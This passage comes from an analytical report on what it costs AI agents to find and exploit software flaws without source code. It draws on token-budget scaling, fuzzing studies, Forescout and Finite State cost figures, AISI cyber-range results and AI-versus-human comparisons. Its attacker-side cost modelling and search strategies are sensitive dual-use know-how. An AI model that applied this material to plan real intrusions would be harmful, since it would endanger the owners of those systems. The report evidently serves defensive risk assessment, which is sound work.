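AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so under the power law the number of tokens should grow at most 2,400-fold, but in these figures it grows a millionfold. The round numbers are only a rough guide, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

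The power law offers one way to estimate the effect of missing source. If, hypothetically, a person needed five times as long to find a flaw in a binary as in the source, an agent might need three to five times as many tokens. But the power law covers only tasks that at least one model solved, so it estimates how many tokens a success takes when success is possible. Without source, it is often uncertain whether an agent can succeed at all.

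### An exchange rate for source code

The logarithmic rule gives a more direct estimate. Suppose an agent with source code and a budget of *T* tokens succeeds in *S* percent of its attempts, where

*S* = *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*T*)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the token budget adds to the success rate. Suppose that removing the source lowers success by *d* points at every budget and leaves *b* unchanged. The agent then needs *d*/*b* doublings to catch up, or 2<sup>*d*/*b*</sup> times as many tokens.

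AISI illustrates the effect of budget with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over log<sub>2</sub>(25) ≈ 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. David and Gervais's agents lost about 34 points without source. At that rate, an attacker without source would need about 6.3 doublings to make up the loss, or roughly 80 times the budget.

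This number is an illustration and nobody should quote it as a measurement. AISI's 5% and 30% are themselves an illustration, and the loss of 34 points comes from different models attacking different targets. Both numbers also sit in an exponent, so fairly small changes to either have a large effect on the answer:

| Loss without source | Extra budget at 5.4 points per doubling | Extra budget at 10.8 points per doubling |
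|---|---|---|
| 4 points (Android apps, Zhang and colleagues) | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 27 points (web services, David and Gervais) | 34 times | 6 times |
| 34 points (all services, David and Gervais) | 80 times | 9 times |
| 41 points (native services, David and Gervais) | 200 times | 14 times |

The Android agents had the compiled app, and their small loss could be chance.

The weakest assumption is that doubling the token budget helps as much without source as with it. If doubling helped only half as much, the factor of 80 would become 80<sup>2</sup>, or 6,400. If extra tokens didn't help, no budget would be large enough.

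The error could also go the other way, because an agent without source has more room to improve. David and Gervais's three independent workers cost about three times as much as a single agent and gained 20 points without source, or almost 13 points per doubling of the budget. If that rate held, the attacker could make up the whole loss with six or seven times the budget, but repeated attempts eventually stop producing new successes, so the attacker would need more than that.

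How much a factor of 80 matters also depends on the starting cost. Eighty times seven cents is less than six dollars, but if a search already costs thousands of dollars with source code, the same factor could put the attack out of reach for most people.

### Longer runs and fresh starts

An attacker can use extra tokens on one long run or on several independent ones. In a long run, the agent can build on what it has learned and correct its mistakes. Independent runs give it more chances to start with the right approach.

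David and Gervais's three workers tested the value of fresh starts. Without source, a single agent succeeded in 33.3% of its runs. If every attempt had the same chance on every target, three attempts would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.333)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 70%

of the time. The actual figure was 53.3%.

The calculation fails because the targets were not equally hard. Without source, no agent succeeded on seven of the 20 services in any of the 15 runs. The single agent's 20 successes all came from its 39 runs on the other 13 services, a success rate of 51%. At that rate, at least one of three attempts should succeed about 88% of the time on those 13 services, or 57% across all 20. That is within two or three runs of the observed result.

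If an agent without source always fails on seven of the 20 services, even unlimited attempts can't raise its success rate above 65% (13 of 20). A single agent with source reached 68.3% on its first try. The checker never accepted an exploit for four of those seven services, even with source. Excluding those four, the limit would be 81%, compared with 85% for the single agent with source.

An agent can fail 15 times on a service it is able to exploit. If it succeeds on average once in 20 attempts, it will fail 15 times in a row almost half the time. Longer runs or better models might also have exploited some of the seven services. But for these agents, working for a few minutes at a time, more attempts alone would probably not have made up for the missing source code at any reasonable price.

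In AISI's example, an attacker could spend 50 million tokens on one long attempt, which has a 30% chance of success, or on 25 short attempts of 2 million tokens each, which have an average success rate of 5%. The better choice depends on why short attempts fail. If each has a 5% chance on every task, at least one of the 25 succeeds 72% of the time, so the short attempts are better. If short attempts always solve the same 5% of tasks and never solve the rest, 25 of them still solve only 5%, and the long attempt is much better.

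Some real tasks need one long attempt rather than several short ones. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten short attempts would not have completed it.

Missing source probably makes long runs more valuable. An agent with source loses little by starting over because it can reread the code, but an agent without source loses everything it has worked out about the program unless it keeps notes. A sensible attacker would save the description of how the program behaves and restart only the search for a flaw, although any mistake in the description would then carry over to every later attempt.

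#### The cheapest length for an attempt

Someone who can make many attempts has to decide when to give up on each one. Irregular proposed judging this by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Under the logarithmic rule, with AISI's example and the simplifying assumption that every attempt uses its whole budget, the numbers look like this:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
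|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Very short attempts are wasteful because almost none of them succeed, and very long ones because the last tokens add so little. The waste is lowest in between, at about 3 million tokens per attempt in this example. AISI and Irregular found curves with this shape when they measured difficult tasks. They attribute the rise for long attempts to runs that can no longer succeed because the model has made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve at any budget.

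The minimum is a good guide for an attacker who is willing to break into any of a thousand programs and can stop early and move on to the next one. An attacker who needs to get into one particular program may have to go far beyond the minimum, because the early successes could all be on other targets. Without source, the minimum probably also moves toward longer attempts, since the agent has to work out what the program does before it can succeed.

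### Fuzzing ran into the same curve

Fuzzing researchers faced this problem before language models were used to find bugs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analyzed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs to learn what happens when a fuzzer gets more machines. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the recorded times as if the same inputs had arrived faster. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so their results are on the optimistic side.

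A fuzzer running on twice as many machines found the same known bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time took far more machines, because each new bug required a multiple of the number needed for the one before. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company whose fuzzers have stopped finding bugs. It runs 100 times as many machines for a month, and finds and fixes five more. An attacker who then runs 100 times as many machines as the company did that month should expect to find at most five more in a month.

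Suppose one random input in a million triggers a program's easiest bug, one in two million triggers the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then uncovers about one more bug. The extra inputs also keep triggering the easier bugs, which have already been found.

An attacker who learns of a flaw from a security update can therefore expect extra computing power to shorten the search proportionally, while an attacker looking for zero-days needs more computing power for each new discovery than for the last.

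Extra computing power sometimes produces no more exploits. In *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, describes running Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, on 54 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The smaller setup had three processor cores and 12 hours per target, while the larger had 50 cores and 24 hours. The larger setup had 33 times as much computing time, but each exploited exactly eight vulnerabilities.

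In 46% of cases, the fuzzer never reached the vulnerable code. In another 39%, it reached the code but never produced an input that exploited the flaw. Many of the flaws required input with a particular structure, such as a valid archive with the right files inside, and random changes almost never produce one. On half of the targets, the fuzzer took at most 15 minutes to reach 95% of the code it would ever reach.

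The team then added language models, which read the code leading to each suspicious operation and wrote inputs intended to reach it. The combined system exploited 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities. With GLM-5, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, it exploited 35, at about an eighth of the cost of the large fuzzing run. Seven vulnerabilities could be exploited only by combining the models with the fuzzer. In one case, a model built an archive that was almost right, and the fuzzer's random changes corrected it.

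These agents succeeded because they had the source code and could read what the program expected. For an attacker without source, the result is mixed. It shows that using tokens to understand a program can be far more effective than using computing time to guess. But the agent needs something to analyze, and an attacker who can only call the program remotely may have to guess, much as the fuzzer does.

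### Where extra tokens stop helping

AISI found that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. They help little when feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Remote attackers are the most likely to face this limit. For example, David and Gervais tested agents on a service with a built-in password, where a larger budget would only have let the agents make more guesses.

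The service can also limit how fast the agent learns. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which covers testing customer-service bots and similar systems through conversation alone, points out that every exchange costs money and counts against rate limits. The same is true of many other online services. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 tokens per request and has a budget of 50 million tokens, enough for 25,000 requests. If the server allows 100 requests an hour, they will take more than ten days. Doubling the token budget won't make the server answer faster. The agent can use the extra tokens to reason more between requests, but that helps only if the answers it already has contain something it missed. An attacker could use many accounts at once, but that makes the attack easier to notice.

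An early mistake can also waste the rest of a long run. If an agent classifies a function as harmless, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the dnsmasq backdoor, it may never return to that function, even with many tokens left. The tool that condenses earlier work could make this worse if its summary keeps the conclusion but drops the evidence. Another agent that starts without the summary has a better chance of noticing the mistake, which is a good reason to split a large budget into several runs even when the task needs long ones.

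Lack of budget is only one of several reasons an agent without source code fails. An attacker usually can't tell from a single failed run which reason applies. The run may have ended just before a breakthrough, or it may have had no chance after the first ten minutes.

### Waiting for a better model

So far, better models have improved results more than larger token budgets have. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 with the same budget, almost six times as many. Using ten times as many tokens increased the number of steps completed by at most 59%.

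Newer models also gain more from additional tokens, which means a larger *b* in the formula above. If *b* doubled from 5.4 to 10.8 points, making up for missing source in the illustration would take nine times the budget instead of 80 times. This again assumes that the improvement carries over to work without source.

AISI found, however, that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Newer models also aren't always cheaper. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about as much per success as GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

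#### Zero Energy

A test that AISI published on December 1, 2026 is the clearest case of a better model succeeding where an older one made no progress. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defenses. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has no deliberately planted weak path for the models to find.

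AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated technical fault ended one more GPT-6 Astra run early.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical effort:

| | Median time | Median cost |
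|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models still needed a large budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs exceeded the 50-million limit of AISI's earlier experiments. Under that limit, AISI would have recorded at least six of the 12 successes as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have done better with more tokens, but because it never succeeded, nobody can calculate how many more it would have needed.

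The agents started on a machine connected to the network, with a standard set of hacking tools but no passwords or other credentials, and no internet access. The only information they received was their task, which was to gain control of the Windows systems in the research department. At first they had query-only access to the company's servers, but as they broke into machines, they could presumably also read and run the compiled programs on them. Their training had probably given them a great deal of knowledge about Windows, because Microsoft and outside researchers have published so much about how Windows networks operate.

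Besides trying known attacks, the agents formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier test networks. Recovering a program's behavior without source requires the same kind of work, and the agents kept it up for hours without help.

Zero Energy is still a poor measure of how much source code helps. No agent had the source for comparison, and the goal was to take over a network. An agent can do that by chaining configuration weaknesses, without finding a new flaw in any program. An attacker facing an unfamiliar product from a small company would also have much less background knowledge.

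The conditions also favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack. One important Windows defense was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines facing the outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise".

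Tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggest that strong defenses can still hold. The model succeeded on every task in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the two tests used different targets and "hardened" can mean different things. Given both results, it is risky to assume either that the newest models can break into anything or that a well-defended system is safe from them.

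An attacker who has only weaker models may spend less by waiting for better ones than by buying 80 times as many tokens. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, estimates that models with downloadable weights are four to six months behind the strongest models. He expects some downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027.

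## What does the search cost in money and working time?

An inference budget doesn't include the hours people spend preparing the tools and checking the model's findings. The security company Forescout has published one of the few studies that count both inference spending and working hours. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) dates the study to November 12, 2026.

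### Ten networking stacks in 90 hours

Forescout's researchers wanted to know what someone with generally available models and a small budget could find. They searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Manufacturers build the same stacks into industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment, so one flaw can affect many products. The researchers had source code for some of the software and only binaries for the rest.

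Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes how the system worked. Conventional scanners first flagged suspicious code using 32 rules based on flaws from the team's earlier investigations, such as copying more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. Agents running Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit each flagged section. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers could step in to guide it.

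The automated analysis took about 10 hours and produced 362 findings, or 312 after the team removed duplicates. Validation took about 80 more hours and confirmed 99 of them. Of these, 66 were new, and 52% of the new ones were rated high or critical in severity. The total of 99 is Forescout's own, but it has some outside support because several projects have issued fixes and Siemens has identified affected products among its building controllers.

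### The price of a confirmed flaw

The automated inspection cost $935. *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) gives this as $2.58 per finding, based on all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false alarms. The cost per confirmed flaw was $9.44, as 99 were confirmed. The tests that ran the software added to this cost, and Forescout estimates that it spent between $1,200 and $2,300 on models in total.

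None of this includes labor. If a skilled researcher costs $100 an hour, which is an assumption, the sum looks like this:

| | Total | Per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All model use, including the $935 | $1,200 to $2,300 | $12 to $23 |
| 80 hours of validation | $8,000 | $81 |
| Together | $9,200 to $10,300 | $93 to $104 |

A confirmed flaw therefore cost roughly $100, at least about four fifths of which was labor. Labor would be the larger part at any wage above $29 an hour. These figures are based on one person working for 80 hours. The labor cost would double if two people each worked 80 hours, and it would be lower if the system ran tests unattended for part of that time.

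Cheaper models would reduce the cost of the search only modestly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the downloadable model DeepSeek 3.2 handled basic tasks in an earlier Forescout test for less than $0.70 in total, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to $25 per million output tokens. Even free tokens would only lower the cost per confirmed flaw from about $100 to $81. Halving the validation time would save twice as much. A cheap model that raised more false alarms could easily make the search more expensive.

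The 90 hours also exclude the work of building the system. The team had to write and refine the scanning rules, prepare environments to run the software, and improve the agents' instructions. If this work took 500 hours, or $50,000 at the same wage, the first 99 flaws would cost about $600 each. If the team then reused the system on nine more batches of software with the same results, the average would fall to about $150. A company or an intelligence agency that searches all year can spread the preparation cost over many targets, but someone who wants to break into a single product has to bear all of it.

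An attacker can also save money, because one good flaw may be enough. Forescout checked all 312 candidates, at an average of about 15 minutes each, and nearly one in three was real. Someone who checked them in random order and stopped at the first real flaw would need about three checks, or less than an hour. That flaw might be useless for an attack, though, and turning it into a working exploit would take more time and money.

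#### Nine months of manual work

Forescout compares the 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis in 2020 and 2021. That work was part of its 18-month *Project Memoria*, which found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks. One person working full time for nine months would have spent about 1,560 hours, or $156,000 at the assumed wage. In that case, the new search used about a twentieth of the labor, and the saving was larger if several people did the manual analysis.

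The comparison is still generous to the AI system, because the 90-hour result benefited from the nine months of earlier research. That research had covered seven of the ten stacks, and the team used its records to help write the scanning rules.

The system also missed most of the known flaws that Forescout used for comparison, rediscovering 33 of 82 (40%). It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic. It had more trouble with flaws in a program's logic or design, such as "random" values that an attacker can predict.

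The average price of $100 is for flaws that this system finds easily. If it also found 40% of the unknown flaws, its 66 new ones would imply about 164 in total, with nearly 100 still undiscovered. The true number could well be higher, because the rules were based on earlier flaws and may have made the known ones easier to find. Running the same system again would probably find a few of the remaining flaws at a much higher price each, as happened with fuzzing.

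### What the missing source added

Forescout's study is unusual in measuring how much more it costs to search without source code. Automated inspection of the binaries cost about six times as much as inspection of source code and took roughly twice as long.

Even at six times the cost, inspection is still inexpensive. If the ten stacks were equally large, inspecting one binary cost between about $100 and $375, depending on how many of the ten were binaries. At the upper end, inspecting ten binaries would cost about $3,700, less than half of the $8,000 for validation.

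False alarms may add more to the cost than inspection does if mistakes in the reconstructed code make them more common. Across the whole study, the team dismissed about two candidates for every flaw it confirmed. If that rose to about four for binaries, and each check still took 15 minutes, the labor per confirmed flaw would rise from $81 to about $136. The extra $55 would exceed the added cost of inspection, which is at most about $30 per flaw if the search finds as many flaws as before.

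More false alarms aren't inevitable, since Claude Code raised fewer from binaries in Zheng and colleagues' small test, though with more specific instructions.

The factor of six compares only the cost of inspecting a program once, so an attacker could pay six times as much and still find fewer flaws. The illustrative factor of 80 from David and Gervais's results compares the cost of achieving equal success.

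### Why one lucky run looks so cheap

A search can cost far more than the run that succeeds. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. That run cost less than $50, but all the runs together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

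Most of the $20,000 went to finding the right file. Each agent focused on a different file, so most runs had little chance of finding this flaw. Someone who already knew the right file might have found the flaw for $50, or for a few hundred dollars after some failures.

The $20,000 runs also produced several dozen other findings, so charging the whole sum to one flaw would be equally misleading. If there were about 40 findings, each cost up to $500 before anyone had checked it. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

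Some searches produce much less. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. At the OpenBSD search's average of up to $20 a run, those scans would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. The model did build exploits that give an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control over it, but an attacker who needed to get in from outside would have spent the money without getting a working exploit.

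Nobody has published a comparable cost figure for a closed operating system. If Forescout's factor of six applied to the OpenBSD search, the same thousand runs would cost up to $120,000. An intelligence agency or a large criminal group could afford that, but few individuals could. This estimate is very rough because Forescout's system worked differently and networking stacks are much smaller than operating systems.

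#### Planning for bad luck

Even the correct average can be too low for someone who needs one particular exploit. Suppose a run costs $30 and has a 5% chance of success. The average cost per success is

$30 / 0.05 = $600

But 20 runs cost $600, and there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the attacker must be able to pay for 45 runs, or $1,350. If the chance of success is zero, which the attacker can't know in advance, the attacker loses all the money spent.

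Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes experiments in which a run that used its full limit of 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Claude Opus 4.5. Heelan gave agents the source code of QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and a flaw in it that was not publicly known. Each agent had ten runs to write exploits that worked despite various defenses. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced more than 40 different exploits, most of them in under an hour.

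That price works out at a dollar per million tokens, far below the $25 that a million tokens of output can cost with Opus 4.6. It is lower because an agent writes relatively little and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. Most of the 30 million tokens were probably earlier conversation, which the model has to process again at every step.

In the hardest task, the agent had to write a file to disk after Heelan had removed the program's own ways of doing so and turned on several modern protections. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and estimates that the true cost was closer to $150.

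These costs include almost no labor for checking, because a script tested whether each exploit had made the program do something it normally cannot, such as open a network connection. Heelan's two conditions for replacing hackers with tokens are that the agent can search for solutions without human help and that the solutions can be checked accurately, quickly and automatically. QuickJS met both, but it is at least ten times smaller than the JavaScript programs inside Chrome and Firefox, so $30 a run is a poor guide to the cost of a browser exploit.

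### Paying for proof

Firmware is much harder to check automatically. Finite State, which sells security tools for connected devices, spent six months using language models to search 35 firmware images from routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and other devices. Finite State (2026) reports that after an initial review, 802 suspected flaws remained that might let an attacker insert commands or code remotely. The team could prove only 68 of them, or 8.5%, with a repeatable demonstration on the manufacturer's compiled software. Successful exploits of memory flaws, a separate category, brought the total to more than 140.

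Some of the other 734 candidates may have been real flaws. Testing firmware without the device usually requires an emulator, and some devices use processors that lack good testing tools. A real flaw can remain unproved because the emulator doesn't imitate the device closely enough. The team also told the model which code an outsider's input could reach, expecting this to help, but it made no measurable difference.

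A low rate of proof makes every proved flaw more expensive. If each check takes *h* hours, an hour costs *w* dollars, and a fraction *y* of the candidates turn out to be provable, the labor cost is

cost per proved flaw = *h* × *w* / *y*

If each of Finite State's 802 candidates took 15 minutes to check, as in Forescout's study, checking them all would take about 200 hours. At the same $100 an hour, that comes to about $300 for each of the 68 proved flaws, compared with $81 in Forescout's study.

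The real cost was probably higher, because demonstrating an attack on emulated firmware usually takes more than 15 minutes. At the assumed wage, one researcher working full time for six months would cost about $100,000, or around $700 for each of 140 exploits. Finite State had a team, so it probably spent more than that. The work also produced a reusable system, so later searches should cost less.

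Flaws in open-source software can take a lot of human work to prove too. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 found an unknown flaw in a widely used media framework and wrote a test that confirmed the underlying error. But proving the flaw in the complete program took human guidance, because the test machines had too little memory and the flaw didn't appear. An automatic check would have recorded the flaw as a false alarm.

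At a larger scale, the checking becomes a bottleneck, because a company can add agents much faster than it can hire and train reviewers. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and selected partners use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *anthropic glasswing receipts* calculated that only 9.8% of the project's findings had reached the developers after five months, and attributed the delay to the human work of validating and coordinating reports.

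Duplicates also take up reviewers' time. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered its count of reported vulnerabilities after learning that many were duplicates of its own earlier findings.

Attackers can skip part of this work. They don't have to rate the severity of each flaw, write a report that a developer will accept, or wait for a fix. Proof therefore takes them less money and time than it takes defenders, but they still have to know whether an exploit works before they rely on it.

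### Six dollars or five hundred

Two experiments on industrial devices show how much the cost of an exploit can vary even when the flaw is already public. Neither team had the source code.

*Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes how the security company Claroty used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce three known flaws in a refrigeration controller. The agent started with the flaws' public catalog entries, the firmware from the manufacturer's website and some analysis tools. In 28 minutes, and for about $6 in model use, it combined two of the flaws into an attack that gave full control of a test device.

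The agent confidently pursued a wrong explanation of one flaw until a researcher redirected the agent and connected it to Ghidra. A person without the researcher's expertise might not have noticed the mistake. If the researcher spent all 28 minutes on the task, the labor cost about $47 at the assumed wage, nearly eight times as much as the tokens.

The second experiment cost far more. Forescout already had a working exploit for one model of industrial controller and used Claude to adapt it to a similar model. The last stage alone took a session of eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in tokens. If the researcher attended the whole session, labor would add about $850. The token cost excludes earlier sessions, in which the agent confirmed that the flaw existed and followed several false leads. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could, for now, have done the job faster and more cheaply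 without AI.

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of flaw and the feedback it gives. One of the refrigeration controller's flaws let an attacker run operating-system commands, and the result of a command is easy to observe. The other controller had a memory flaw, and the researchers had no debugger for the device. A failed attempt crashed it, which revealed little about why the attempt had failed. Once the agent worked out why its attempts were failing, it produced two working versions of the exploit within 12 minutes.

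Experiments on real equipment can also destroy it. When Forescout's researchers asked Claude to extend the exploit, one attempt permanently disabled the controller. Heelan similarly distinguishes attacks that an agent can develop offline from those it has to work out inside the target's own systems. A failed attempt offline uses some tokens, but one wrong action on a live system can alert the defenders and end the whole operation, however many tokens are left. An attacker who can only query a service has to do the entire search on the live system, unless they can first build a good enough copy.

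## How does AI compare with human attackers on the same work?

Researchers seldom give agents and people the same work. About 12% of the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed compare an agent with humans, while 36% compare one with conventional tools. The comparisons that do exist measure different things, and people often merge them. An agent that finishes a task in a tenth of the time may still miss the flaw that an expert would have found. For attacks without source code, the evidence currently looks like this:

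| | Who is ahead | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task | AI, if it can do the task at all | Good for small programs and exercises |
| Cost | Usually AI, but by less once people have to supervise or check it | Fair |
| Reach (how many targets get examined) | AI | Good, although false alarms use up part of the gain |
| Hardest flaw found | People in tests from 2025, unclear for the newest models | Weak |

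### An hour for a person, eleven minutes for an agent

The best measurements of human speed come from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), which timed 48 reverse engineers, half self-described experts and half novices, on two small programs without source code. Each program had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants could read the binary in IDA Pro but couldn't run it, and had to explain in writing how an attacker could access a protected file.

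One program, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. A good explanation had to mention that one command also opens files in other users' folders, and that the encryption keys are weak. Each key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker has at most 65,536 keys to try. The other program, RPC, imitates a server with its own protocol.

Experts took an average of 65 minutes on RPC and 69 on Secrets, while novices took 71 and 70. The two groups differed much more in understanding, which was scored from 0 to 8. Experts scored 5.4 on RPC and 4.2 on Secrets, and novices scored 3.8 and 2.5. At 450 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read a product with a million lines, so human analysts, like agents, have to choose what to read.

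Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two binaries to nine models and compared them with the ten people who had understood the most per minute on each program. They used seven of the eight points, leaving out the one for a fully correct solution:

| | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
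| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The top three models did about as well as the best people at understanding the programs, and took about 11 minutes per program. The people took 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it privately.

The scoring suited language models, though. Three of the seven points for RPC and two of the points for Secrets were for naming standard algorithms in the code, such as a well-known encryption method. The programs had also been public before some of the models finished training. The study covers recovering a program's behavior and finding the flaw, but not building a working exploit.

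The models also worked in a way that may not carry over to large programs. On RPC, a median of 82% of the strong agents' moves were jumps between functions with no direct connection, compared with 7% for people. People mostly returned to functions they had already seen (86% of their views) and wrote names and comments into the file as they learned. In the best runs, the agents added no notes and kept everything in their working memory.

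That works as long as the program's decompiled code fits in the model's working memory. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% of Linux system programs but 39.1% of Windows applications exceeded a million tokens, the limit of the largest models they tested.

In another test, the agents could read the original source instead of decompiled code. The three strong models then looked at fewer functions (65% instead of 89% on RPC, and 33% instead of 73% on Secrets) but understood these small programs no better. On RPC, they had little room to improve because they were already close to full marks.

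### Measuring tasks in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses time horizons to compare models with people across many tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, which means the model should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure doesn't measure how long the model takes, which may be much less.

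The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it calculated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in one year by a factor of

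2<sup>12/*d*</sup>

which is 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or almost two years at 4.7 months each. But Mythos Preview, announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

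AISI therefore has no precise horizon for these models, let alone for the stronger ones that followed. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and a test can't measure a horizon beyond its longest tasks. It also allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, to keep new results comparable with old ones. Without this cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved the sixth long task on every attempt without the cap.

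The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising such a cap from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The figures come from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals and used 291 tasks. Lyptus measured horizons at 50% reliability, an easier standard than AISI's, and estimated that they had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

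Longer tests include The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take experts about 20 hours according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An updated version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. The Astra models have since taken over the better-defended Zero Energy network, but AISI's published time horizons don't include the Astra models.

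Time horizons help track progress, but a model with a horizon of several hours can't necessarily replace an expert for that long. Task length is only a rough measure of difficulty. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview with up to 50 million tokens, the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, but failed the rest. Every exercise has a solution, whereas someone examining a real product doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. AISI doesn't give separate horizons for tasks with and without source code.

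### Ten professionals on a live network

The most realistic head-to-head test took place on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Each could actively work for up to ten hours, with a student's account and a computer with standard hacking tools. The participants mostly had to learn about the machines by sending requests to them, so their access was close to query-only.

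The researchers tested several existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts other agents on individual targets and a further component checks their findings. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS once each, and counted the first ten hours:

| | Reports | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, together | 71 | 69 (97%) | About $60 each |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 (82%) | $59 |
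| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | $18 |

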